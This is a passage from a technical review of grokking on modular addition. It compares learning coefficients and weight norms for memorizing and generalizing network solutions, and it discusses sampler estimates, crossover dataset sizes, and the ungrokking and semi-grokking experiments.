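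Here λ_gen grows with the dataset, because each new example adds a memory weight that must stay at zero in the generalizing solution. This happens even though the existing weights already predict the new example and don't need to change, which was the reason for assuming that λ_gen stays fixed.

The same count holds for real networks under squared loss. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) showed that the exact fits usually form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) covers networks with several outputs, where the dimension is d − bn for d weights, n examples and b outputs per example. If small changes to the weights at an exact fit can adjust all bn outputs independently, the loss is quadratic in the bn directions off the surface and λ = bn/2. We call such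 a point a regular exact fit. Chen and colleagues use the same kind of count for their polygons. The hexagon fixes three more weights than the pentagon, so its λ is higher by 3/2.

The theorem about exact fits holds "generically", meaning that it may require an arbitrarily small change to the data. Correct sums are special data because a small random change to each target would stop the rule from fitting the targets exactly. The theorem is therefore a better guide to memorizing solutions than to generalizing ones, which may be more degenerate.

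### A bound on the generalizing solution

Even a degenerate generalizing solution can't have a λ above bn/2 if there are regular exact fits arbitrarily close to it. Any ball around the solution then contains a smaller ball around a regular exact fit, where the volume of good weights is proportional to ε^(bn/2). The larger ball contains at least that volume, so its volume can't shrink faster as ε decreases, and its exponent is at most bn/2.

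If each memory weight aᵢ in the small model instead contributes aᵢ² to the output, and all the answers are positive, λ is still n/2 at the memorizing solution. Around the generalizing solution, u can vary by about ε^(1/2) and each aᵢ by about ε^(1/4), so the volume is proportional to ε^(1/2 + n/4) when n is above 2. This gives λ = (n + 2)/4. For 100 examples, λ is 25.5 at the generalizing solution and 50 at the memorizing one. The generalizing solution therefore has the advantage, but its λ still grows with the dataset.

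The condition about nearby fits is necessary. If three weights must satisfy the single equation x² + y² + z² = 0, the only exact fit is the origin. The loss is the square of the left side, so the good weights form a ball of radius ε^(1/4), and λ is 3/4 even though there is only one fitted output. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) cites the theorem that in any set defined by analytic equations, the points where the set is locally smooth are dense. This nearly supplies the condition, but a set can be smooth at a point where the outputs don't respond independently to the weights. For example, a single weight with loss w⁴ has only one exact fit, which counts as a smooth point, and λ there is 1/4.

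Where the condition holds, a regular memorizing solution never has a lower λ than the generalizing solution. The crossover formula assumes that the memorizing solution has the lower λ on small datasets, so something other than a lower λ must favor memorization on those datasets.

### What can still produce a crossover

When the two coefficients are equal, which kind of solution is favored can depend on how much space each occupies among the exact fits, which enters the free energy through its constant terms. Yoshida and colleagues prove a dataset-size threshold of this type. They consider a network that can represent the true function exactly and pick one of its exact fits to the training data at random. Each new example removes a dimension from the set of exact fits that miss the true function and leaves the set of those that compute it unchanged. Let k be the number of weights minus the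 dimension of the set of weight vectors that compute the true function. With at least k + 1 examples, a random exact fit generalizes with probability 1.

In well-behaved cases with one output per example, this result translates simply into learning coefficients. With n ≤ k examples, both kinds of solution have λ = n/2, and the generalizing ones are rare because they form a thin slice of a larger surface of exact fits. Beyond k examples, the generalizing solution's λ stays at k/2 while that of the others keeps growing. The crossover formula gives the same threshold with λ_gen = k/2 and c = 1/2, but here the coefficients are equal below the threshold.

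The threshold can be far below the number of weights in the trained network. For deep linear networks, it is at most one more than the number of parameters in the smaller network that generated the data, however large the trained network is. For ordinary fully connected networks, the upper bound also depends on the trained network's width. For example, if a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and one output generates the data, and the trained network has 100 hidden neurons, the threshold is at most 157 examples, although the trained network has 1,201 weights. In the small model with one memory weight per example, k grows with n, so the dataset never reaches the threshold.

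Yoshida and colleagues tested the bound on linear networks with two, four and six layers. They drew weights at random until they had 1,000 sets with a training loss below 0.01, which avoids any bias from the optimizer. The test losses were consistent with the bound. The proof assumes noiseless data and inputs from a continuous range, where a wrong function is almost never right on a new random input. Modular addition has only p² inputs, and a lookup table that returns 0 by default is right on about 1/p of the unseen ones, so the count of dimensions is only a heuristic for that task.

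The prior can also produce a crossover when the coefficients are equal. In the small model, suppose every answer is 1 or −1 and the rule contributes (u/10)·yᵢ to each output, so the rule alone gives the correct answers when u = 10. A Gaussian prior penalizes the squared length of the weights, which is 100 for the rule and n for n stored answers. Among the exact fits, the posterior is centered on the shortest weight vector, where the rule contributes a fraction n/(n + 100) of each output.

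| Training examples | Share of each output supplied by the rule |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

The scale of 100 examples is again the rule's fixed complexity divided by the complexity added by storing one example. But the change is gradual because a line of exact fits connects the two solutions, whereas a sharp switch would require two separate phases.

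Another possibility is that memorizing solutions are degenerate. Under squared loss, modular addition with p = 113 has 113 outputs per example, so a regular memorizing solution adds 56.5 to λ for each example and would reach a generalizing solution's coefficient of 452 after eight examples. For a crossover at several hundred examples, memorizing solutions would have to be far more degenerate. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates for random tables, about one dimension per example, suggest that they are, although the sampler's finite temperature could also lower these estimates.

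### Capacity, finite inputs and cross-entropy

λ can't grow with the dataset forever, because it is at most d/2 for a network with d weights. The two-layer architecture of Cullen and colleagues has 3p weights per hidden neuron, so with p = 53 and 100 neurons it has 15,900. At 53 outputs per example, a regular exact fit would reach the ceiling of 7,950 with 300 examples, about 11% of all inputs. Beyond that point the network generally can't fit arbitrary labels exactly, and memorization starts to lose through its training loss. A memorizing coefficient can also level off earlier, and in the formula of Cullen and colleagues the width of the network caps it. If it levels off below λ_gen while the fit is still good, more data will never make the generalizing solution the simpler one.

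The set of inputs is also finite, so when the training set contains all p² pairs, every exact fit computes the same function on them, and the fits can differ only in mechanism. Watanabe's theorem applies to this comparison if the loss is suitable. For a network that squares its hidden values and trains with squared loss on all p² inputs, Levine poses as an open problem whether, near an exact fit built from sines and cosines, every exact fit with the smallest λ has the same form. The first nontrivial case is p = 5 with nine hidden neurons.

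The theorem takes n to infinity by drawing independently from the p² pairs, with repetition. For p = 113, it takes about 128,000 draws on average to see every pair once. In grokking experiments, n is the number of distinct pairs, so it never exceeds 113² = 12,769.

Many networks train with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can usually lower this loss further by scaling up its outputs. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no minimum w* at which to define λ. Lau and colleagues adopt conditions that exclude this case: the set of weights must be bounded, and the model must give zero probability to exactly the outcomes that never occur. A network with the usual softmax output violates the second condition when it learns sums, because it gives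 some probability to every answer and only one is correct.

If a model has one weight w and a loss of about e^(−w), the loss is below ε only when w exceeds log(1/ε). If the prior density is e^(−w), the probability of such a weight is ε, so the exponent of ε is 1. If the density is proportional to e^(−2w), the exponent is 2. Under a Gaussian prior, the probability falls faster than any power of ε, so there is no finite exponent. Capping w creates a minimum at the cap, and the loss rises linearly as w decreases from there, so λ is 1 instead of the usual 1/2.

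Squared loss avoids the problem if the network can fit the targets exactly with finite weights. Random errors in the labels would also give the population loss a minimum at finite weights, but not the training loss. If each pair appears only once in the training set, the network can memorize the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the training loss again falls toward zero as the weights grow.

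## Measured learning coefficients of memorizing and generalizing networks

Few people have estimated λ for both memorizing and generalizing solutions, and nobody appears to have done so while changing only the number of examples. Most of the evidence comes from two studies. Panickssery and Vaintrob compared networks trained on addition with networks trained on random tables. Cullen and colleagues derived formulas for both solutions and tracked λ during training. Their results differ on whether the generalizing solution's λ grows in proportion to network width. If it does, the crossover size λ_gen/c may also depend on width.

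### Addition compared with random tables

Panickssery and Vaintrob's network replaces each of its two input numbers with a short list of learned values. It multiplies the two lists by separate matrices, adds the results and applies a smooth nonlinear function. A final matrix produces p scores, one for each possible answer. In Panickssery and Vaintrob's example settings for p = 53, from *DevInterp / use of SGLD to estimate learning coefficient*, each list has 12 values and there are 48 hidden neurons. This gives 60p + 1,152 = 4,332 weights.

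The researchers trained five networks for each of five primes p between 23 and 53, and estimated the learning coefficient λ with the sampler of Lau and colleagues. The average estimates were close to 8p, which is 184 at p = 23 and 424 at p = 53. This is about twice the theoretical minimum of 4p, whereas the researchers had expected theory and measurement to differ by more than a factor of ten.

A network often runs the clock algorithm at several speeds at once, with a separate circuit for each. The number of circuits hardly affected the estimates. At p = 53, it varied between 4 and 7 from run to run, but the estimates stayed within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob explain this by the way the circuits' flat regions cross in weight space. For the loss a²b², for example, λ is 1/2 both where the two flat lines cross and elsewhere along them. They suggest that the slope is 8p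 instead of 4p because the sampler stays among solutions that run at least two circuits.

The factor of two may depend on the convention for λ, since 4p counts dimensions and the estimator returns half the number of dimensions. If Panickssery and Vaintrob compared the estimate with 4p without converting, their networks exceed the minimum by a factor of four.

To measure memorization, they kept the architecture and replaced addition with a random table. They varied the table size p from 5 to 40 in steps of 5 and trained on 80% of the pairs. Up to p = 25, the estimated learning coefficient matched the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. They trust the estimates only in this range, because the number of weights grows in proportion to p while the number of examples grows as p², so the networks could not fit the larger tables with a loss near zero. Above p = 25, random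 tables still gave higher estimates than addition, but the estimates followed the quadratic less closely.

The trusted range for random tables overlaps with the range of primes only between 23 and 25. At p = 23, the two fits give learning coefficients of 423 for memorizing and 184 for generalizing. This is good evidence that memorizing a nearly full table is more complex than learning addition in this architecture, but much weaker evidence about how the gap depends on n.

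The random tables were also commutative, so the entry for (3, 7) was the same as the entry for (7, 3). A table with p = 25 has 625 ordered pairs but only 325 independent entries, and a random 500 of the pairs would include about 308 of them. The estimate therefore comes to about 1.6 per independent fact. The network applies separate matrices to its two inputs, so it may well have stored (3, 7) and (7, 3) separately. But the symmetry was the only pattern in the tables that a network could generalize. A network that learned to ignore the order would have less to store, and it could answer about 77% of the held-out pairs correctly, because their mirror images are in the training set.

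| p | Training examples (0.8p²) | Independent facts among them | Fit for addition (8p) | Weights in the example architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 | 40 | 1,452 |
| 10 | 80 | 51 | 80 | 1,752 |
| 15 | 180 | 113 | 120 | 2,052 |
| 20 | 320 | 198 | 160 | 2,352 |
| 25 | 500 | 308 | 200 | 2,652 |

The numbers of training examples and possible inputs both rise 25-fold from the first row to the last, and the numbers of answers and weights rise too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of n from the effect of p. The crossover argument assumes that a network with p = 25 would have an estimate near 250 if it had stored only 250 entries, and nobody has checked this assumption.

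The missing experiment is to train networks on 100, 200, 300 and more entries of one random table, keeping p and the architecture fixed, and to estimate λ with the same sampler settings each time. A second series, trained on addition, would test whether λ_gen stays constant as n grows.

*Memorization in image classification* (2026) varies the size of a training set with random labels, but it measures how many times a network has to see an example before memorizing it. If networks store examples independently, that number should not depend on the number of other examples. This prediction is close to the idea that each example adds a fixed amount of complexity, but training time and λ are different quantities. The study also found that networks that perfectly memorize the same random labels disagree substantially on unseen inputs, so the same data has many memorizing solutions, and their λ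 could differ too.

In one unpublished experiment, the memorizing model had a lower λ than the generalizing one. Lakkapragada (2025) mentions it in a footnote to *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*. The task was fitting sine waves, and the experiment compared a wide neural network, which memorized, with a linear regression on sines and cosines, which generalized. The two models have different weight spaces, so the result doesn't contradict Panickssery and Vaintrob, who kept the architecture the same. But it shows that a memorizing network doesn't always have the higher estimate.

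### Formulas for a quadratic network

Cullen and colleagues study a network simple enough for exact calculation. Each hidden neuron has one weight for every possible value of a and one for every possible value of b. The neuron adds the two weights that match the input and squares the sum. Each of the p outputs is a weighted sum of the K hidden neurons, and training minimizes the squared error.

For the memorizing solution, they freeze the first layer at its random starting values and train only the output weights. This is an approximation to early training, when the output weights can fit the labels before the first layer has moved much. The problem is then ordinary linear regression on K fixed features, and λ is half the number of independent directions in which changing the output weights changes the outputs:

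λ_mem = ½·p·min(l, K).

The number l is the dimension of the space of features that hidden neurons could compute on the data. If l is smaller than K, some neurons are redundant because the others can produce their features. Cullen and colleagues show that l is at least 2p − 1. For networks with more than 2p − 1 but far fewer than p² neurons, they therefore place λ_mem between ½·p·(2p − 1) and ½·p·K.

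For a generalizing solution, they let both layers vary. Each neuron has 2p input weights and p output weights. One direction has no effect, since doubling a neuron's input weights and dividing its output weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged. A typical solution that uses all K neurons therefore has

λ_gen = ½·K·(3p − 1).

In the main experiment, where p is 53 and K is 1,024, the memorizing λ is between 2,782.5 and 27,136, and the generalizing λ is 80,896. Cullen and colleagues describe the reverse order, in which grokking takes a network from a memorizing solution with a higher λ to a generalizing one with a lower λ.

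Combinations of squared neurons can produce a feature that is 1 on any chosen pair and 0 on every other pair, so over the full table l is p² = 2,809. This is larger than K, so λ_mem is at the upper end of its range, 27,136. The generalizing formula still gives almost three times as much for any width well below p², because it counts 3p − 1 weights per neuron while the memorizing formula counts p. The memorizing solution would have more directions to count if its first layer could also vary.

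The generalizing formula also gives a larger λ than the data allow. It treats two networks as different if their outputs differ on any numerical input, but in modular addition the only inputs are the p² pairs. With 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, the loss depends on 148,877 numbers, so counting directions can't give a λ above half of that. The limit is lower still if λ refers to the training set, because Cullen and colleagues trained on 40% of the pairs, or about 1,124.

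| What is counted, for p = 53 and K = 1,024 | Number of directions | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound of Cullen and colleagues | 5,565 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | 54,272 | 27,136 |
| Typical generalizing solution | 161,792 | 80,896 |
| Limit for either solution over all 2,809 pairs | 148,877 | 74,438.5 |
| Limit for either solution over 1,124 training pairs | 59,572 | 29,786 |

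Cullen and colleagues allow for solutions with fewer distinct neurons, which partly resolves this problem. For these solutions, the effective number of neurons, K_eff, replaces K in the generalizing formula. λ_gen then falls below 27,136 only if K_eff is 343 or less, about a third of the network, and below the lower bound of 2,782.5 only if K_eff is 35 or less. They don't report K_eff for any trained network, nor do they compare the two formulas at the sizes used in the experiments, either in the main text or in the appendices. The formulas alone therefore don't establish which solution has the lower λ.

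Frozen features also can't fit the training set exactly in this experiment, because K features can match arbitrary labels on at most K examples, and there are 1,124 examples but only 1,024 features. If the labels were unrelated to the features, about 9% of the labels' squared length would remain as error. The network could still classify nearly every training pair correctly, because the largest output would usually be the right one. But the first layer would have to change for the loss to reach zero, and the memorizing formula assumes that it stays fixed.

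With fewer than K examples, the frozen network can fit any labels, and the formula behaves much as the crossover argument requires. If λ refers to the n training pairs, l equals n, so λ_mem = ½·p·n. It grows by 26.5 per example at p = 53, until n reaches K and the growth stops. Setting this equal to the generalizing λ gives

n* = K_eff·(3p − 1)/p,

or roughly three examples for every neuron the rule uses. A crossover then exists only if the rule uses less than about a third of the neurons. This is an extrapolation from two formulas that count different weights, but it makes a prediction that the 4p argument doesn't. If wider networks use more neurons for the rule, they should need more data before the rule is favored.

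### Width and the scale of the estimates

Cullen and colleagues tested the generalizing formula by training networks with various values of p and K and estimating λ at the end of training. The estimates grew linearly in both p and K, which is consistent with the formula. But the memorizing value, ½·p·K, is also linear in both, or very nearly. The two formulas differ in slope by a factor of about three, but the experiment can't distinguish them because Cullen and colleagues trust their estimates only up to an unknown scale factor.

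Networks of every width generalized, but λ grew linearly with width. If they had all learned the same small circuit and left their other neurons redundant, λ would have stayed the same. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the wider networks are not small solutions with spare neurons attached. K_eff may still be much smaller than K, but it would have to grow in proportion to K.

Panickssery and Vaintrob found that λ depended much less on network size. Their largest network had more than three times as many weights as their smallest, but its λ was only slightly higher. The studies used different nonlinear functions, and Panickssery and Vaintrob's networks represent each input as a short vector, which limits how many features the hidden neurons can use. Either difference could have affected the results, but neither study varied them.

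The sampler may also contribute to the estimates. At p = 53, the generalizing formula reaches the limit set by the 1,124 training pairs at about 377 neurons. In wider networks, a λ defined on the training set should stop growing. If the estimates keep rising linearly past that width, they must reflect something besides the exact λ, such as how far the sampler moves.

Cullen and colleagues show how large such effects can be. They took one trained network and changed only the sampler's step size and the strength γ of the pull toward the trained weights. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude. A single bowl-shaped direction shows why γ matters. If the loss is (h/2)·w², where h is the curvature, a sampler that works perfectly returns

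½·nβh/(nβh + γ)

instead of the true value of ½. The estimate is close to ½ only if nβh is much larger than γ.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates λ during training for an addition network with the same layer sizes as Panickssery and Vaintrob's example. It sets nβ to 2, while Cullen and colleagues set it to 30. Both use γ = 5. The default nβ, n/log n, would be 160 for 1,124 examples.

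| Value of nβ, with γ = 5 | Estimate at curvature 1 | Estimate at curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (*Superposition as Lossy Compression*) | 0.143 | 0.002 |
| 30 (Cullen and colleagues) | 0.429 | 0.028 |
| 160 (default for 1,124 examples) | 0.485 | 0.121 |

Every entry would be 0.5 if the estimate were exact. Steep directions contribute almost the full 0.5 and shallow ones almost nothing, so an estimate partly measures how many directions are steep enough to count. This is a problem for any series in which n varies, because the default nβ rises from 6.7 at 20 examples to 80 at 500. With γ = 5, a direction with curvature 1 would contribute 0.29 at 20 examples and 0.47 at 500, so the change in nβ alone would raise its contribution by about two thirds.

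Lakkapragada found a similar shortfall in a model whose λ is known. A polynomial of degree d should have a λ of about d/2, but the estimates were lower, especially when the inputs were restricted to the narrowest range. Lakkapragada suggests that restricting the inputs makes some coefficients redundant, but no coefficient is exactly redundant, because two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A likelier explanation is that high powers of numbers below one barely affect the loss (0.5²⁰ is about one millionth), so the loss changes too little in some directions for the sampler to detect. The training sets also had only 500 points, so for degrees well above 500 the training loss couldn't constrain all the coefficients.

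These errors don't undermine comparisons made at one n with the same settings if the gap is large, but they make it risky to combine numbers from different studies. For example, dividing Panickssery and Vaintrob's 8p by a value of c someone else estimated with a different sampler would not give a meaningful crossover size.

### λ over the course of training

Cullen and colleagues compared memorizing and generalizing weights in networks that pass through both phases. In their 100 grokking runs with p = 53 and K = 1,024, they estimated λ from the training data at regular checkpoints. During the long delay after the networks had fitted the training pairs, λ rose to a peak, then fell while accuracy on held-out pairs rose sharply. It kept falling for a while after held-out accuracy had saturated, then reached a plateau.

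This supports the claim that the generalizing weights are less complex than the memorizing ones on the same data. The sampler settings stayed fixed, so the comparison avoids most of the problems with scale. Cullen and colleagues saw the same pattern for other values of p, width, learning rate and weight decay. In their runs, larger learning rates went with a lower peak and a shorter delay, but they present the connection between the peak and the delay as an interpretation and don't derive it.

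The network already classifies its training pairs correctly while λ is rising toward its peak, so the memorizing solution has no single λ. The value depends on whether we measure it just after the network has fitted the data or at the peak. This complicates the two-phase picture, because the free-energy comparison needs one value for the whole phase and the training curve doesn't determine which one to use.

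The intermediate checkpoints aren't minima either, so the sampler can drift toward lower loss. Panickssery and Vaintrob therefore computed the gradient at the checkpoint and allowed the sampler to move only at right angles to it. They explain in the discussion of their post that this keeps the sampler from quickly escaping to a region with lower loss. The loss has zero slope at the checkpoint in the allowed directions, but the checkpoint can still be a saddle point. They call the resulting numbers an ad hoc extension of λ, with no exact theoretical value to compare them to.

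With this method they also found that λ followed the held-out loss, but a commenter was not convinced. The commenter read the plot as showing that the held-out loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, with no clear sign of the change in the λ curve. The λ estimate did start to climb faster, but the falling training loss could explain that.

The estimated learning coefficient can follow the loss on unseen data, even though it is computed using only training data, because it also depends on the weights, which determine the network's output on every input. Memorizing and generalizing weights can produce the same training loss but respond differently to perturbation. The curves show that this response distinguishes the two on this task.

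Watanabe's formula for the expected error, λ/n, can't explain the curves directly, because n is fixed in these runs. The values don't match either. A network with 4,332 weights has a λ of at most 2,166, so with 1,124 training examples λ/n is at most 1.93. Guessing uniformly among 53 answers gives a loss of log 53, or 3.97, and a network that has memorized its training data can do worse on unseen pairs, because it is often confidently wrong. The estimated λ can follow the shape of the held-out loss during grokking, but λ/n does not predict the value of that loss.

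If differences in free energy drive the transition, they might also predict how long it takes. By analogy with chemical reactions, whose rates depend exponentially on energy, Lakkapragada tested whether a larger fall in free energy means a shorter wait between memorizing and generalizing. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs with p = 53, 168 grokked, and among those, larger falls were weakly correlated with shorter waits. In a second test, on the toy model with polygon solutions, the sign of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada identified the transitions. The rate of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between two states, not on the difference in energy between them. Nobody has measured the barrier here, and Lakkapragada lists doing so as future work.

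Other quantities follow the same course as λ during grokking, which makes it hard to show that λ is especially informative. Cullen and colleagues tracked the total curvature of the loss, the sum of the curvatures in all directions. It rose and fell with λ until the networks had generalized, then began to increase again while λ continued to fall. They interpret this as the network using fewer directions but becoming more sensitive along those that remain. The difference matters for theory, but during the transition curvature was about as informative as λ.

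The length of the weight vector is another candidate. In reruns of the addition experiment with half of the pairs used for training, its curve nearly matched that of λ, but no general theorem links the two. With a Gaussian prior, the squared length affects the constant term of the free energy, whereas λ multiplies log n. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* reports late stages of training in which λ falls while the weight vector gets longer.

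Grokking in this architecture doesn't require a penalty on long weights, since Panickssery and Vaintrob list settings under which a network grokked with no weight decay. But even without a penalty, the generalizing weights could be shorter than the memorizing ones, so that result doesn't show whether length or λ is the better explanation. On modular addition, the solution with shorter weights also seems to have the lower λ, so a curve from a single training run can't separate the two explanations.

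## The same argument in terms of weight size, and its tests

Varma and colleagues base their argument for a critical dataset size on the length of the weight vector instead of λ. They also varied the number of training examples while keeping the task and architecture fixed, which nobody appears to have done for λ.

### Why weight decay favors efficient circuits

Their networks give each possible answer a score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities. Even after a network fits every training example, larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss, so this loss alone would make the weights grow. Weight decay opposes the growth with a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector:

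total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2)·‖w‖².

The length ‖w‖ is the *weight norm*, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Training settles where making the logits larger would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the loss.

A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm. Suppose memorization needs a norm of 20 to produce certain logits on the training set, and the rule needs a norm of 10 to produce the same logits. The penalty on the squared norm is then four times as high for memorization, so a network can lower its total loss by strengthening the rule and weakening the stored answers, even if both fit the data perfectly.

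For the rule to arrive late, it has to be slower to learn as well as more efficient. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and one correct only on the training set. Training could change only how strongly each table contributed to the output. When the correct table was more efficient but slower to strengthen, the simulation reproduced grokking. When it was less efficient, the test loss never fell. When both tables strengthened at the same speed, the test loss fell without a delay.

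### Efficiency and the number of examples

Suppose we train a network on n examples, add one more and train again. If the new network were more efficient than the old one, it would also have had a lower total loss on the original n examples, and the first round of training should have produced it. So efficiency should not increase as the dataset grows. It stays the same if the old network already predicts the new example, and it usually falls otherwise. A generalizing circuit therefore keeps its efficiency, while a memorizing circuit loses some with nearly every new example. Varma and colleagues assume that memorization is more efficient than generalization for tiny datasets (say, fewer than five examples). At some larger size, which they call the critical dataset size, the two are equally efficient.

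This argument concerns the actual training set, so it avoids the problem of defining λ for a memorizing solution. But it gives only the direction in which efficiency changes. If each stored example added a fixed amount s to the squared norm, and the rule's squared norm were R², the crossover would be at R²/s examples, which has the same form as λ_gen/c. Varma and colleagues don't assume a fixed amount, and Vikrant Varma confirmed in a 2024 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP that the theory doesn't predict a number.

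The weight-size argument predicts that the critical size won't depend on the strength of weight decay, α. Doubling α doubles the penalty on both circuits, so training still favors the more efficient one. Only the training time should change.

### Measuring each solution separately

Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 with one-layer transformers. They measured memorization alone by training networks on random labels, which have no rule to find. They measured the rule alone by training on large datasets and keeping only the networks whose outputs came almost entirely from the clock algorithm.

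In that algorithm, the logit for answer c is a sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), one for each speed k that the network uses. A network's logits for all inputs and answers form a list of 113³ = 1,442,897 numbers. Each of the 56 possible speeds defines a direction in the space of such lists, and these directions span the trigonometric subspace. A network counted as a pure example of the rule if more than 95% of the norm of its logits lay in this subspace.

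The researchers then plotted weight norm against dataset size, with a separate curve for each range of logit values. The curves were flat for the rule but rose for random labels, so storing more random examples with the same confidence took larger weights. Both results agree with the theory, and the flat curves are the closest thing to a direct test of the premise that the rule's complexity doesn't depend on n.

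However, the flat curves come from large datasets, so they don't show how large the weights must be to implement the rule near the critical size. Tests with random labels may also overestimate the weight size needed to memorize real sums, because random labels usually give 3 + 7 and 7 + 3 different answers.

Efficiency also varied a lot between networks trained from different random starts, especially among the memorizing networks, some of which were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suggest that each algorithm has many versions, such as clocks with different speeds, and that the random start determines which one a network learns. If so, each run has its own critical dataset size.

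### Ungrokking

To find the critical size, Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they got every one right, then continued training on a random subset. On small subsets, the networks went back to memorizing. Training accuracy stayed at 100%, but accuracy on the other sums fell to nearly zero. The final accuracy on those other sums changed sharply with subset size, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay were almost identical.

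Their appendix gives the clearest measurement of the threshold. They used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 examples, each about 25% larger than the one before, with ten random starts per size. Final test accuracy was near 0.7 at around 800 to 1,000 examples, or 6% to 8% of all inputs. The larger of the two predictions from λ, 904, falls in this range, although it came from a different architecture and an extrapolated fit.

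The result is hard to explain if grokking is only a matter of finding the right representation of the numbers, because these networks had already found it. In ordinary catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while learning from new data, but here the researchers only removed examples.

They repeated the experiment on nine other tasks, including other modular operations and the composition of permutations, with 100,000 further training steps for each. In many cases accuracy fell below 100%, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the transition again didn't depend on weight decay.

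That independence can't hold for every strength of weight decay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that networks grokked only within a narrow range of weight decay and failed to generalize above or below it. This is consistent with the theory, which assumes that the network can still fit its data and has had enough time to settle.

### Mixtures and semi-grokking

Near the critical size, a network could use only the more efficient circuit or combine the two. In the toy model of Varma and colleagues, which of these happens depends on how quickly outputs grow with the weights. In a network with κ layers, ReLU activations and no biases, doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2^κ. If P is a circuit's norm at strength 1, its norm at strength s is therefore s^(1/κ)·P, and its penalty is proportional to s^(2/κ)·P².

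If κ is above 2, each additional unit of strength adds less to the weight penalty than the one before, so the penalty is smallest when the most efficient circuit has all the strength. The same is true at κ = 2, where each unit adds the same amount. If κ is below 2, each unit adds more than the one before, and the penalty is smallest when the circuits share the strength, each in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)).

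| κ | Strength of rule ÷ strength of memorization, if memorizing needs 10% more norm | Same ratio if memorizing needs twice the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 1.33 | 8 |
| 1.8 | 5.6 | 262,144 |
| 2 or more | rule only | rule only |

The strength of weight decay doesn't appear in these ratios.

In the experiments, the networks behaved like mixtures. At a fixed weight norm, the ratio of the rule's logits to the remaining logits rose steadily with dataset size, over six orders of magnitude. Varma told AXRP that a mixture should retain some memorization even on large datasets, and therefore show a small gap between training and test loss, which does occur. But every path through a transformer passes through at least two weight matrices, so the toy model, taken literally, would put κ at 2 or more and predict a single solution instead of a mixture. Its scaling rule therefore probably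 doesn't carry over to these networks.

If mixtures are possible, some networks trained from scratch near the critical size should end at middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues call this *semi-grokking*. They trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, hoping the two circuits would happen to be evenly matched in some runs. Of the 200 runs, at least six clearly ended at middling accuracy, one of them at 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully.

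| Starting weights | Training examples | Share of inputs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already computing the rule | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | about 0.7 |
| Random | 1,532 | 12% | about 0.55 for ten million passes, then 1 |
| Random | about 2,000 | 16% | about 0.7 |

In the run with 1,532 examples, the weight norm dropped suddenly when accuracy rose to 1. Varma and colleagues take this to mean that the network had learned a more efficient version of the rule. They expect that many of the six runs would have generalized fully with more time. That makes semi-grokking weaker evidence than ungrokking, because a network at middling accuracy may not have finished training.

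The threshold also depends on where training starts. A network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach an accuracy that a network already computing the rule kept with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept". On small datasets, networks that started with the rule always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started at random, so training from random weights had not found the best available solution. Ungrokking is therefore the better measure of which solution the loss favors, because training from scratch also depends on how hard that solution is to find.

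### How weight norm differs from λ

The weight norm measures how far the weights are from zero, whereas λ measures how fast the volume of good weights around them shrinks. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates the difference with a model that multiplies each of three numbers by its own weight and adds the results. The model trains on a single sum, 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so any weights that add up to 3 fit perfectly. With weight decay, training first reaches the plane of exact fits and then moves along it to the shortest weight vector, (1, 1, 1), which makes the model do ordinary addition.

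| Weights | Squared norm | λ on the training set | Output for 2, 5 and 1 (correct answer 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 9 | 1/2 | 6 |
| (2, 0.5, 0.5) | 4.5 | 1/2 | 7 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1/2 | 8 |

The norm distinguishes the rule from the other exact fits, but λ can't, because the exact fits form a flat plane that looks the same from every point on it. Now suppose we write the first weight as 2v and train v. The model can still represent the same functions, but the exact fit with the smallest norm is now v = 1 with the other weights at 0.5, which gives the wrong answer (second row of the table). λ is still 1/2 everywhere on the plane.

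Lau et al. and Cullen et al. proved this invariance, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) counts it as an advantage over measures of generalization based on weight norms. The invariance helps in describing a solution but not necessarily in predicting training, because weight decay acts on whichever coordinates the programmer chose. In the model with 2v, weight decay would lead to the wrong answer.

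Varma and colleagues' curves therefore don't show that a memorizing solution's λ grows with n. In the earlier model with one memory weight per example, λ was the same at every exact fit, and the crossover came entirely from the lengths of the weight vectors. Their transformers could work the same way, and nobody appears to have estimated λ for them.

There is one idealized case in which the two measures agree. Take a network whose outputs grow as the square of its weights, and let P be the norm at which each correct logit exceeds the others by 1. With cross-entropy, a loss below ε requires a gap of about log(1/ε), and therefore a squared norm of P²·log(1/ε). Under a Gaussian prior proportional to exp(−(a/2)·‖w‖²), the probability of such weights is roughly

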